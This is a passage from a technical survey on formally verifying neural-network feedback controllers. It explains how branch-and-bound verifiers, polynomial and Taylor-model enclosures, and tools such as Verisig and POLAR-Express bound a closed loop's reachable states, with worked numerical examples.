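Both cases satisfy the requirement, and the bound is now exact.

A program can split either the input set or a neuron. Splitting the input set halves the range of one input. Li and colleagues describe a rule that multiplies each input's range by its coefficient in the current linear bound and picks the input with the largest product, since that input contributes most to the bound's spread. Their verifier can process tens of thousands of parts of the input set at once on a graphics processor. Input splitting works well with a handful of inputs but badly for images with thousands of pixels.

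Splitting a neuron means treating the cases where its input z is ≥ 0 and ≤ 0 separately, so that its ReLU is linear in each. The bound computed for each case must also take the sign of z into account. β-CROWN does this without solving a linear program. When z ≥ 0, adding βz to the output F can't lower it for any β ≥ 0, so an upper bound on F + βz is also an upper bound on F. β-CROWN then searches for the β that gives the lowest bound. α,β-CROWN, the tool that Li and colleagues describe, combines this method with the adjustable slopes.

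Splitting enough neurons makes every ReLU linear within each branch, so the method can eventually give an exact answer for ReLU networks. It still needs 2ⁿ branches in the worst case, but it saves time when coarse bounds are enough to close most branches early.

A reachability program usually needs the range of the network's commands rather than a yes-or-no answer. Everett describes a way to compute this range. The program first runs the network on random inputs and records the range of the outputs. It then splits the input set into parts and stops splitting any part whose computed range lies inside the recorded range, because that part can't widen the answer.

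### What current verifiers can handle

Ladner and colleagues report on a yearly competition that tests verifiers on networks without a plant. The table shows some of the 2026 results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which ran on a rented server with one graphics processor. The time limits are averages per question, except for the aircraft networks, where the limit is fixed.

| Task | Weights and biases | Inputs | Time limit | Solved |
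|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone's controller | 275 | 6 | 27 seconds | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | about 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 30 seconds | 152 of 180 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

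The aircraft networks give a rough measure of progress. In 2017, Reluplex could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods, but its runs on the aircraft networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within the time limit of just under two minutes.

Much of this depends on branch-and-bound. One entrant, SuperSimple, deliberately left out splitting and used only a counterexample search and linear bounds. It proved 54 of the 139 aircraft properties that hold. On a malware classifier, it proved 120 of 121, so some trained networks hardly need splitting.

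NNV first simulates the network to look for a counterexample, then tries over-approximations with star sets, from coarse to fine. It uses exact propagation only if those fail and the network allows it. It solved 177 of the 186 aircraft questions. For larger networks, it also has a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

The tools keep changing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a claim by the α,β-CROWN team that a new way of discarding already settled parts of the input set can cut running time by more than half on some stability proofs. The runner-up in the 2026 competition was a new tool, Vibecheck, which its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write over two months.

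The judges penalised eight of the thirteen tools for at least one wrong answer, with one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA and 94 for NeuralSAT. The tally includes claimed violations without a valid counterexample, which are less dangerous than false proofs. Tools have to supply the input that shows a violation, but they don't yet have to supply a proof that others can check when they claim a property holds. Ladner and colleagues call requiring such proofs a longer-term goal. They also note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the networks run with rounding. PyRAT, however, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

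The cruise-control network has about 100 hidden neurons and is smaller than the aircraft networks. Bounding one evaluation of a controller this size is rarely the main obstacle, though the loop has to repeat it 50 times.

### What makes a network hard to bound

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The drone benchmark's network has only 275, yet PyRAT solved 8 of its 80 questions and NNV solved 9, although both did well on the much larger aircraft networks. VGG16 has 500,000 times as many weights as the drone network, and four tools solved at least 15 of its 18 questions. Some of those questions let only a single pixel vary, which probably leaves most neurons stable.

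Unstable neurons matter more. The area between a ReLU's graph and its upper line is |l|·u/2, so halving the range of z around zero cuts it to a quarter. A stable neuron adds no error and never needs splitting. The competition's ReLUSplitter benchmark exploits this by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, if z is always positive, then

ReLU(z) = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t,

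and choosing t in the middle of z's range replaces one stable neuron with two unstable ones. On a mix of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 questions, but NNV solved fewer than half.

Large weights magnify the error at each unstable neuron. Suppose a network contains two copies of the same neuron, with output weights K and −K. Their contributions cancel, so the output is always zero. Because linear bounds relax each copy separately, the tightest output range they can give when the neuron's input is between −1 and 1 is [−K/2, K/2]. Trained networks seldom contain exact copies, but they often compute small outputs as differences of large numbers.

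Errors compound with depth, because loose bounds in one layer can make stable neurons in the next look unstable. Suppose the layer after G contains the neuron ReLU(G − 0.6). Since G never exceeds 0.5, this neuron always outputs zero. But a program using the looser bound G ≤ 0.75 calculates that the neuron's input could reach 0.15, so it has to relax the neuron, which adds more approximation error.

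Designers can train networks to be easier to bound, for instance by penalising wide interval bounds during training, but this can make the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained in this way and tested with α,β-CROWN at a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. One classifier, trained and tested for changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel, classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and 6.6% of its questions timed out. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but 14.3% of its questions timed out. For a classifier trained and tested for changes four times as large, only 1.3% of the questions timed out, but its accuracy was 57.2%.

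## Why separate bounds on network and plant fail in a loop

Given one program that bounds a network's commands and another that computes a plant's motion, the obvious way to analyse the loop is to alternate between them. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, worked this out for feedforward networks with any of the usual activation functions. A few months earlier, they and two colleagues had published a version for piecewise linear plants with ReLU controllers. The method starts from the initial set and repeats four steps in every control period:

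1. Compute all the readings that the controller may receive from states in the current set.
2. Bound the network's output over those readings, which gives a set of commands.
3. Pass both sets to a plant analyser. It computes every state the plant can reach by the next reading if it starts anywhere in the state set and receives any command in the command set.
4. Use the result as the new current set.

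If the computed sets all miss the unsafe set, the program answers "safe". Otherwise it answers "uncertain".

The scheme is sound by induction. The initial set contains every starting state. If the current set contains every state the loop may be in, then for each such state x, the command set contains κ(x), so the plant analyser covers the pair (x, κ(x)) and the next set contains the state that follows. Every set up to the horizon therefore contains all the states the loop may be in at that step. This holds for any sound network verifier and any sound plant analyser. Wang and colleagues consider this the main attraction of such methods, because engineers can combine mature tools without inventing or proving anything new.

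But the plant analyser also covers every pair (x, u) in which u is the command for some other state. For the cruise controller, it combines the shortest gap with the acceleration that the network would command at the longest gap. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, observe that this amounts to treating the controller as an adversary. The computed sets allow any command in the range at every step. This is the same dependency loss that occurs between two neurons, but here it occurs between the network and the plant.

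### A loop that halves its state

A plant with one state variable and a network with two neurons are enough to see the damage:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ,  u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x), starting from [−1, 1].

The first neuron is active for positive x and the second for negative x, so the network always outputs u = −0.5x. The state therefore halves at every step, and after ten steps the true set is about [−0.001, 0.001].

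In the alternating scheme, the network verifier finds that the commands over [−1, 1] range from −0.5 to 0.5, which is exactly right. The plant analyser then adds the two intervals:

[−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5].

Each later step likewise widens [−r, r] to [−1.5r, 1.5r]. After ten steps the bound is 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7, about 59,000 times the true value. The bound allows for trajectories the system cannot follow, such as 1, 1.5, 2.25 and so on. The first step of this trajectory adds 0.5 at x = 1, but the network commands −0.5 there and commands 0.5 only at x = −1.

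Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, make the same objection: outside pathological cases, a controller does not apply both of its extreme commands at every state. Their remedy is to keep the linear bounds from the network verifier as functions of the reading, instead of reducing them to two numbers. On [−r, r], the two neurons satisfy

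0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5r,
−0.5x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5r.

Multiplying the first line by −0.5 and the second by 0.5, and adding them, gives

−0.5x − 0.25r ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.25r.

The program adds x before it looks for the largest and smallest values:

0.5x − 0.25r ≤ x + u ≤ 0.5x + 0.25r.

For x in [−r, r], the next state lies in [−0.75r, 0.75r]. The computed set now shrinks by a quarter at each step, more slowly than the true set, which halves.

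Splitting the set at zero removes the remaining error. On [0, r], the first neuron is stable and the second always outputs zero, so both linear bounds reduce to u = −0.5x and the next set is [0, 0.5r]. The other half behaves symmetrically. Each half stays on its own side of zero, so one split at the start is enough for all ten steps. The same split helps much less when the network and plant are bounded separately. On [0, 1], the commands range from −0.5 to 0, so the next state is bounded by [−0.5, 1], and the two halves together still cover [−1, 1].

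The table shows how far each computed set extends from zero.

| Steps | True set, or linear bounds after one split | Linear bounds, no split | Separate ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 57.7 |

### A stabilising controller can look unstable

If the unsafe states are those with |x| ≥ 2, the loop's state never gets closer to them than the starting set, but using separate ranges produces a false alarm after two steps. An engineer who saw only the computed sets would conclude that the state might diverge.

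The same problem arises for any plant xₖ₊₁ = a·xₖ + uₖ that needs its controller, uₖ = −c·xₖ, in order to settle. Each step multiplies the width of the true set by |a − c|, but bounding the plant and controller separately gives a factor of |a| + |c|. A plant that doesn't settle on its own has |a| ≥ 1, so |a| + |c| is also at least 1 and the computed set can't shrink, however good the controller is. A stronger controller makes the bound grow faster, because its commands span a wider range.

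The scheme does better on plants that settle by themselves. Xiang and Johnson used it to show that a loop avoids a given unsafe region for ten steps. Their plant had two state variables and their network had five hidden neurons, both with randomly chosen coefficients. The eigenvalues of the plant's matrix are about 0.46 and −0.64, so without commands its state would shrink towards zero, and so would the errors in the computed sets. The errors can also stay too small to matter when the horizon is short or the initial set is very small.

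### How the errors compound

With more than one state variable, the wrapping effect multiplies the error from lost dependency. Suppose a plant rotates its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees per step and the network's command cancels half of the result, so the loop again halves its state. Starting from the square with corners at (±1, ±1), the computed sets extend this far in each coordinate after ten steps:

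| | Command tied to the state | Separate ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Sets that rotate with the motion | 0.001 | 57.7 |
| A new axis-parallel box at every step | 0.031 | 1,845 |

Enclosing the reachable set in a box enlarges it by a factor of √2 per step, and losing the link between state and command enlarges it by a factor of 3. The computed set still shrinks if boxes are the only source of error, but it more than doubles at every step when both errors are present.

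In a real loop, the growth also compounds. A larger state set loosens the bounds on the network's commands. If the plant is nonlinear, it also loosens the approximation of the plant's motion. Both effects enlarge the next state set.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) separates the two kinds of error in a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network replaces the camera. The state is the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. An earlier method divided the possible states into a grid of rectangular cells, bounded the steering angle φ over each cell, and computed where the aircraft could go next. At the aircraft's speed and wheelbase, holding a fixed steering angle for one second changes the heading by about tan φ. The method calculated the highest possible new heading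 by adding the highest θ in the cell to the highest tan φ.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) gives the controller's steering law as φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, where the network estimates position p and heading error θ from the image. The controller therefore steers back harder as the heading error grows. At a fixed position and for small angles, perfect estimates would shrink a range of headings to 56% of its width in one second. Bounding heading and steering separately and adding their extremes gives a range 144% as wide as the original.

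The earlier method then replaced each result with all the grid cells it touched, which added a second error at every step. Cai and colleagues reduced both errors by analysing the network and the plant as one function, often over several control periods at once. The final set from the earlier method was 175% larger than theirs.

Keeping the link within each step isn't always enough. Everett and colleagues tested their linear bounds on a plant with a position and a velocity, controlled by a ReLU network with ten hidden neurons. Between steps, the program stored only a box, which discards the link between position and velocity. The computed box grew to about 850 times the area of the smallest box around the simulated states, and the program couldn't verify a five-step safety problem. Dividing the initial set into 16 parts reduced the ratio to about 21 and made the proof possible, but raised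 the running time from 0.6 to 10 seconds.

### Why a better network verifier does not help enough

In the scalar example, the network verifier's range of [−0.5, 0.5] was exact, so no amount of branch-and-bound would change the factor of 1.5. Xiang and Johnson cut the network's input set into small boxes to tighten its output range, and found that a finer cut gave smaller reachable sets. But in their example the plant analyser still added the commands from all the boxes to the whole state set, so a finer cut could only bring the command range closer to its exact value.

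Used only to compute a range for u, the linear bounds give [−0.75r, 0.75r], which is wider than the [−0.5r, 0.5r] from plain intervals. But when they are used in the loop, the computed set shrinks instead of growing, because they preserve how the command varies with the state.

The alternating scheme performed poorly in a test by Wang and colleagues even with α,β-CROWN, a verifier much more precise than the interval arithmetic of the early experiments. They combined α,β-CROWN with Flow\*, passing the range of commands from one to the other as an interval, and compared the combination with their own tool, POLAR-Express, which carries the command through the network as a polynomial in the initial state. Over 30 problems with up to 12 state variables, the combination proved no property, disproved two, and returned "unknown" for the other 28, while POLAR-Express settled all 30.

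The combination was also slow, although α,β-CROWN itself is fast. On a version of the cruise-control problem, it ran for half an hour without producing an answer, while POLAR-Express finished in under 3 seconds. Wang and colleagues explain that once the sets grow large, the plant analyser takes longer on every later step.

Some tools that compute ranges did well in this comparison. CORA and JuliaReach, which Wang and colleagues put in the same category as the combination, both settled most of the problems, though CORA's sets failed to contain the simulated trajectories on one of them. These tools use zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes, which can represent dependencies between variables that intervals can't.

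### The effect of control frequency

A controller that takes readings more often can usually correct errors sooner, but it is harder to verify because the analysis needs more steps to cover the same length of time.

The scalar loop can be read as a continuous plant, x′ = v, whose controller commands v = −x and holds the command for half a second. Ten steps then cover five seconds. With n readings per second, the true set changes by a factor of 1 − 1/n per period, and separate ranges give 1 + 1/n. After five seconds, the sets extend this far from zero:

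| Readings per second | True set | Separate ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 57.7 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 117 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 145 |

The error from lost dependency grows with the frequency but levels off, since the last column never exceeds e⁵ ≈ 148. An error of fixed size at every step makes the bound grow without limit as the frequency rises. Suppose a program keeps the command tied to the state but rounds each set outwards by 0.01. At two readings per second, its bound settles at 0.02. At 100 readings per second, the loop shrinks the set by only 1% per step, which only cancels the rounding, so the bound stays at 1.

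This problem is severe for grids. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divided the states of the taxiing aircraft into 16,384 cells, each at least 15 centimetres wide. At 5 metres per second and a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft drifts sideways by less than a centimetre in a hundredth of a second. If it starts near the edge of its cell, it can still cross into the next one. Because of Maler's false transitivity, the modelled aircraft can then cross another cell every hundredth of a second, so in one second it could move 15 metres sideways instead of 0.87 metres.

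ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues measured the share of starting cells from which their fixed-frequency analysis could verify that the aircraft stays on the runway. The share was 90% at one reading per second, 89% at two, 76% at ten and zero at 100. The network was the same each time, and nothing in these results suggests that the aircraft would leave the runway at the higher frequencies. Verifying the controller at one reading per second does not verify it at 100, because the two loops have different trajectories.

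They also analysed the limiting case, in which the controller adjusts its command continuously. In each cell, they replaced the network with a linear function of the state plus an error margin. This ties the command to the state, and the analysis no longer needs a separate step for each reading. The analysis cleared 84% of the cells.

That result depends on error margins that are mostly unproven. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used the verifiers α,β-CROWN and nnenum to check whether the network stays within them. For about 80% of the cells, neither verifier could confirm or refute this, even with time limits of up to 12 hours. The verifiers confirmed most of the remaining margins, but found a few that the network exceeded by about 5%. Widening all the margins by a tenth reduced the cleared share only to 83%, but most of the wider margins also remained unproven.

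## Enclosures that keep the control tied to the state

The linear bounds that made the scalar loop's computed set shrink are the simplest case of a more general method. For the current set of states, a program looks for a simple function p and a number ε such that

p(x) − ε ≤ κ(x) ≤ p(x) + ε for every state x in the set.

It gives the plant analyser p and ε instead of a range of commands. The analyser treats each command as p(x) plus an unknown error of at most ε, where x is the state at the latest reading. This covers the true command for every state, so the result is still sound. Overestimation now depends on ε rather than on how widely the commands vary across the set.

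Most programs use a polynomial for p, because a Taylor-model analyser such as Flow\* can substitute one polynomial into another. Suppose the state at some reading is q(z) + J, where z is the initial state and J is the remainder. The command is then p(q(z) + J) + [−ε, ε], which expands to a polynomial in z with a new remainder. Since the state and the command are both functions of z, their common parts can cancel, even many control periods later. Wang and colleagues call this a functional over-approximation, to distinguish it from one that only bounds ranges.

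The remainders do not cancel in this way. Suppose a program replaces the scalar loop's network with −0.5x and an error of up to 0.001. If the state has remainder J, the command has remainder −0.5J plus the new error. J and −0.5J come from the same source, so their true sum is 0.5J, but an interval doesn't record its source, and interval arithmetic makes the sum 1.5 times as wide as J. After ten steps, the polynomial part has shrunk to about 0.001z while the remainder has grown to ±0.11. If the program tracked the source of each error, the remainder would stay below 0.002. So a method needs both a small ε and a way to stop old errors from growing.

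### Fitting one polynomial to the whole network

Sherlock, a program that Souradeep Dutta and colleagues developed for ReLU networks, finds p by regression:

1. It runs the network on sample states from the current set and fits a polynomial to the commands.
2. It replaces the polynomial with a piecewise linear function whose distance from the polynomial is easy to bound.
3. It finds the largest difference between this function and the network by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here they are 0 or 1, depending on whether a ReLU is inactive or active.

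The sum of the errors from the last two steps is ε. A poor choice of samples makes ε larger but can't make the result unsound.

For a single ReLU with inputs between −1 and 1, the best quadratic approximation is x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16, which is never more than 0.0625 from the ReLU. Sherlock's procedure would give a slightly larger bound. If the piecewise linear function has four equal pieces, it differs from the quadratic by up to 0.031, so ε is 0.094. With eight pieces, ε falls to 0.070.

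When one polynomial fits badly, Sherlock can use several, each for part of the set. Its main restriction, as *ReachNN* points out, is that it only handles ReLU networks. A sigmoid would make the mixed-integer program nonlinear. The solver can take exponential time, as can exact propagation with star sets.

*ReachNN* introduces a program that accepts any network whose output changes at a bounded rate, including networks that mix activation functions. It uses Bernstein polynomials, which have an explicit formula and need no fitting. For a function f on the interval from 0 to 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

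B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, d,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from d. The weight on f(k/d) is the probability of getting k heads in d tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x, so B(x) is an average of f that gives most weight to points near x. For several inputs, the program evaluates the network on a grid and multiplies the weights for the separate inputs.

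To bound the error, the program first computes a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. For each layer, it multiplies the norm of the weight matrix by the steepest slope of the activation function, and L is the product of the results. The steepest slope is 1 for ReLU and tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid, but the program uses a smaller value if interval bounds show that the neurons stay on a flatter part of the curve.

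A theorem on Bernstein polynomials then gives a bound without any further evaluation of the network. If the m inputs have degrees d₁ to d_m and the widest input range has width w, the error is at most

(L·w/2)·√(1/d₁ + … + 1/d_m).

For the single ReLU and degree 2, this gives a bound of 0.71, although the true error is 0.25. The program therefore usually divides the set into small boxes. It compares the polynomial with the network at the centre of each box and adds L times the box's diagonal to the largest difference. With 100 boxes, the bound for the ReLU is 0.265, and it approaches the true error as the boxes shrink.

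This sampling limits the method. Suppose L is 10, every input has a range of width 0.1, and L times each box's diagonal may be at most 0.01. A network with two inputs then needs about 20,000 boxes, but one with six inputs needs about 2 × 10¹⁴. At a microsecond per box, the six-input network would take nearly seven years for one control period. Wang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ReachNN, say that methods of this kind can't handle systems with more than a few dimensions.

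The polynomial makes a large difference in small systems. *ReachNN* describes a plant with two state variables and a network that mixes ReLU and tanh. When the analysis used only the range of commands, the computed sets grew out of control by step 25. With Bernstein polynomials, the program proved that the system is in its target region after 35 steps. It couldn't prove the same for a pure tanh network on the same plant, even with a smaller ε (0.012 compared with 0.015). A small error in the command doesn't guarantee a proof, because the result also depends on how the loop amplifies errors and how much room the target leaves.

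### Verisig: turning the network into a hybrid automaton

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019), in *Verisig*, found a way to use an existing plant analyser for the network as well. The sigmoid satisfies a quadratic differential equation,

σ′ = σ(1 − σ).

Let z be the input of a neuron, and let g(t) = σ(tz), where t is an artificial time. Then

g′ = z·g·(1 − g),  g(0) = 1/2,  g(1) = σ(z).

Solving this equation from a starting value of 1/2 over one unit of time therefore gives the neuron's output. A similar equation works for tanh, whose derivative is 1 − tanh².

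The whole network becomes a hybrid automaton with one mode for each layer and one extra mode at the start. Each neuron in a layer has two state variables, g and z. The automaton computes the command as follows:

1. On entering the mode for a hidden layer, a reset calculates z = Wy + b from the previous layer's outputs y, sets every g to 1/2, and sets the artificial clock to zero.
2. The variables g follow their equations until the clock reaches 1.
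3. The automaton moves to the next layer's mode. For a linear output layer, the reset calculates the command directly.

The plant's state is held fixed while the automaton computes the command. The plant then moves for one control period, and the automaton starts again. Because the automaton computes exactly the same function as the network, the only approximation error comes from the analyser. Ivanov and colleagues used Flow\*, whose Taylor models can carry the dependence on the initial state through the modes.

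For a sigmoid network with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, the resulting automaton needs seven modes and 40 variables in addition to the plant's variables, and the analyser has to integrate through all five layers in every control period. Ivanov and colleagues found, however, that running time grew only linearly with the number of layers. The method excludes ReLU networks because the ReLU doesn't solve a smooth differential equation of this kind.

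Large starting sets are also hard to analyse. In one test, a network drives an underpowered car up a hill, and the car may first have to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The network's commands vary so much with the starting position that Ivanov and colleagues had to divide an interval only 0.2 units wide into 13 parts and analyse each separately.

### What is decidable for sigmoid networks

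Ivanov and colleagues also asked whether an algorithm could verify a sigmoid network exactly, that is, decide whether all inputs that satisfy given polynomial conditions lead to outputs that satisfy other polynomial conditions. Their result concerns the network without a plant.

Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide any statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons and the usual logical connectives and quantifiers. A sigmoid also contains an exponential, and nobody knows whether statements with exponentials are decidable. They are if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This unproved claim in number theory says that if the numbers z₁, …, z_n are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n of the 2n numbers

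z₁, …, z_n, e^(z₁), …, e^(z_n)

are algebraically independent, meaning that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients vanishes on them. Since one can write a sigmoid network as a list of equations with exponentials, the theorem follows:

If Schanuel's conjecture is true, the verification of sigmoid networks with rational weights and biases is decidable, for any number of layers.

For networks with one hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues remove the exponentials and don't need the conjecture. Suppose a neuron computes σ(2x/3 + b). With the new variable y = e^(−x/3), the output becomes

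1/(1 + y²e^(−b)),

which is a ratio of polynomials if e^b is rational. The same substitution works for all the neurons in the layer if its denominator is a common multiple of the weights' denominators. In a second hidden layer, the exponentials would contain these ratios, and the substitution would no longer remove them.

This second theorem requires each input to lie in an interval and e^b to be rational for every bias b in the hidden layer, with a similar requirement for the ends of the intervals. But computers store biases as rational numbers, and e raised to a nonzero rational power is never rational, so a stored network meets the condition only if all these biases are zero. Ivanov and colleagues consider the assumption mild because arbitrarily small changes to the parameters can satisfy it. The theorem then applies to the changed network, which differs slightly from the one in the controller.

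The Verisig paper also shows that the problem is decidable for any number of layers, whether or not Schanuel's conjecture holds, if the algorithm may loosen every constraint by a small amount δ. None of these results makes verifying the whole control loop decidable over unlimited time. In practice, Verisig relies on over-approximation, like the other programs.

### Taylor models, one layer at a time

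Integrating a differential equation is a roundabout way to evaluate a function with a known formula, and Ivanov and colleagues already suggested looking for a cheaper representation. Their later program, Verisig 2.0, works with polynomials directly, as do POLAR and its successor POLAR-Express. All three pass a Taylor model through the network layer by layer:

1. Write the network's inputs as a Taylor model in the initial state.
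2. Apply the layer's weights and biases to get a Taylor model for each neuron's input.
3. Bound the range of each neuron's input.
4. On that range, replace the activation function with a polynomial and an error interval.
5. Substitute the Taylor model of the neuron's input into this polynomial, and move terms above a chosen degree into the remainder.

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the command as a polynomial in the initial state. The program only has to approximate functions of one variable, so it avoids ReachNN's grid over the state space. The polynomials can still have many terms, and every neuron needs its own, so POLAR-Express processes the neurons of a layer in parallel.

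Verisig 2.0 uses Taylor expansions in the fourth step, which requires a differentiable activation function. POLAR and POLAR-Express also try a Bernstein polynomial and keep whichever gives the smaller remainder after the fifth step. They compare at that point because a more accurate polynomial can produce a larger remainder. Substitution multiplies the error from earlier layers by roughly the polynomial's slope, so a flatter polynomial may give a smaller total error even if its own error is larger. Wang and colleagues give an example with a sigmoid.

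A ReLU has no derivative at zero, so a Taylor expansion fails whenever a neuron is unstable. Bernstein polynomials still work because they only require the function to be continuous. The general error bound compares the polynomial with the activation function at sample points and adds a margin for the error between those points, much as ReachNN does for the whole network. For the ReLU, POLAR-Express has an exact formula for the bound.

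Suppose the neuron's input ranges from a to b, with a < 0 < b. Because the ReLU is convex, its Bernstein polynomial B never falls below it. Left of zero, the ReLU is flat and B doesn't fall, so the gap can only grow towards zero. Right of zero, the ReLU has slope 1 and B has a slope of at most 1, so the gap can't grow any further. The largest gap is therefore B(0). The program shifts the polynomial down by half this amount and obtains

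ReLU(x) ∈ B(x) − B(0)/2 + [−B(0)/2, B(0)/2].

For stable neurons it uses x or 0, with no error. The table compares several enclosures of a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 1.

| Method | Polynomial | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | x/2 + 1/4 | ±0.25 |
| Bernstein, degree 2, with 100 samples | (x + 1)²/4 | ±0.265 |
| Bernstein, degree 2, with the exact formula | (x + 1)²/4 − 1/8 | ±0.125 |
| Best possible quadratic | x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16 | ±0.0625 |

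With sampling, the quadratic has a larger error than the zonotope's straight line, so it is worth using here only with the exact formula. The exact formula also saves the time spent on sampling. On one benchmark with three state variables, POLAR-Express computed tighter sets than POLAR and took 1.8 seconds instead of 7.1. The error falls slowly as the degree rises, because a polynomial can't follow the corner at zero. It is still ±0.094 at degree 4 and ±0.02 at degree 100.

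These programs also have to limit how much the remainders grow. If each layer encloses the incoming remainder in a new box, the wrapping effect occurs inside the network. Suppose one layer's linear part rotates a square remainder by 45 degrees and the next layer's rotates it back. Enclosing the result in a box after each rotation would double the square's width, even though the rotations cancel.

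POLAR-Express avoids this with symbolic remainders. It stores the original box and the matrices that act on it, multiplies the matrices together, and computes an enclosing box only at the end. In the example, the product is the identity matrix, so the square keeps its size. This works for the linear part of each layer's polynomial, but the program still uses interval arithmetic to evaluate how the higher-degree terms affect the remainder. Verisig 2.0 limits remainders by preconditioning, the change of coordinates that Flow\* uses for the plant.

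### Wide sets and Chebyshev polynomials

Taylor expansions also fail for smooth activation functions if the neuron's input varies too much. A Taylor polynomial's accuracy away from its expansion point depends on the function's behaviour at complex numbers. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) becomes infinite where e^(−z) = −1, and the nearest such points to zero are ±πi, so its Taylor series around zero converges only for inputs less than π from zero. For tanh the limit is π/2. Beyond the limit, adding more terms makes the approximation worse.

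Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, replace the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev interpolant, which matches the function at points spread over the whole interval, more densely near the ends. The interpolant converges as long as the function is smooth and has no singularity on the interval, however close its complex singularities are. They prove that a high-degree Taylor polynomial can't have a small guaranteed error on an interval wider than the convergence limit. A Chebyshev interpolant can cover an interval of any width, and for wide intervals the degree it needs grows roughly in proportion to the width.

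The table gives their largest errors for the sigmoid on the interval from −4 to 4, where its values stay between 0.02 and 0.98.

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.00000000006 |

In their experiments, Xie and Alanwar mostly use degree 4, where the Chebyshev error is about a third of the Bernstein error. The advantage over Bernstein polynomials is therefore much smaller in a typical computation than in the last row, but the advantage over Taylor polynomials is already large at this degree.

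The difference matters most for controllers that blend two control laws with a steep sigmoid σ(x/τ). The sigmoid's Taylor series around the switching point converges only within a distance of πτ, or about 0.31 for τ = 0.1. This distance grows for expansions around points farther away, so a Taylor-based program has the most difficulty where the controller switches laws. It can split the set into narrower parts, but this takes more computation.

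Xie and Alanwar store the sets as polynomial zonotopes and change only how each nonlinear function is approximated. They report that this turned some closed-loop answers from "unknown" into proofs. Their guarantees apply to discrete-time plants. If the model comes from a differential equation, the guarantees don't cover the numerical integration error or the states between steps, though the paper explains how to add both. The change makes no difference for polynomial plant equations, and for sines, cosines and exponentials it at most doubles the width of the interval that a polynomial can cover. It offers no comparable gain for ReLU networks, because the corner of a ReLU lies on the real line.

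### Converting between Taylor models and zonotopes

Taylor models suit nonlinear plants, and zonotopes pass through ReLU layers quickly. Christian Schilling and co-authors combine the two in a method that JuliaReach implements. Each time the controller reads the state, the program encloses the state's Taylor model in a zonotope, passes the zonotope through the network, and converts the resulting set of commands into a form the Taylor-model analyser accepts.

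A one-variable example shows what such a conversion can keep. Suppose the state is

x = 1 + z + 0.2z² + [−0.01, 0.01], with z between −1 and 1.

The linear term becomes a generator with coefficient α₁ = z. Since z² lies between 0 and 1, the quadratic term lies between 0 and 0.2, so the zonotope is

1.1 + α₁ + 0.11α₂.

If the network commands u = −0.5x, it maps this zonotope to −0.55 − 0.5α₁ − 0.055α₂. Converting back, the program replaces α₁ with z and turns the last term into a remainder. Adding the command to the original Taylor model of the state gives

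x + u = 0.45 + 0.5z + 0.2z² + [−0.065, 0.065],

which ranges from 0.085 to 1.215. The true range is 0.095 to 1.105. If the conversion kept only the range of commands, the result would be −0.915 to 2.215. Most of the benefit comes from using the same variable z for the state and the command.

In every control period, the conversion loses the link between the curved part of the state and the command. This loss matters most when the set is strongly curved. The number of generators is also a problem, because every unstable neuron adds one. A degree-four polynomial with 100 generators as variables could have 4.6 million terms, so the program has to merge most of the generators into the remainder.

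### Linear bounds over the whole loop

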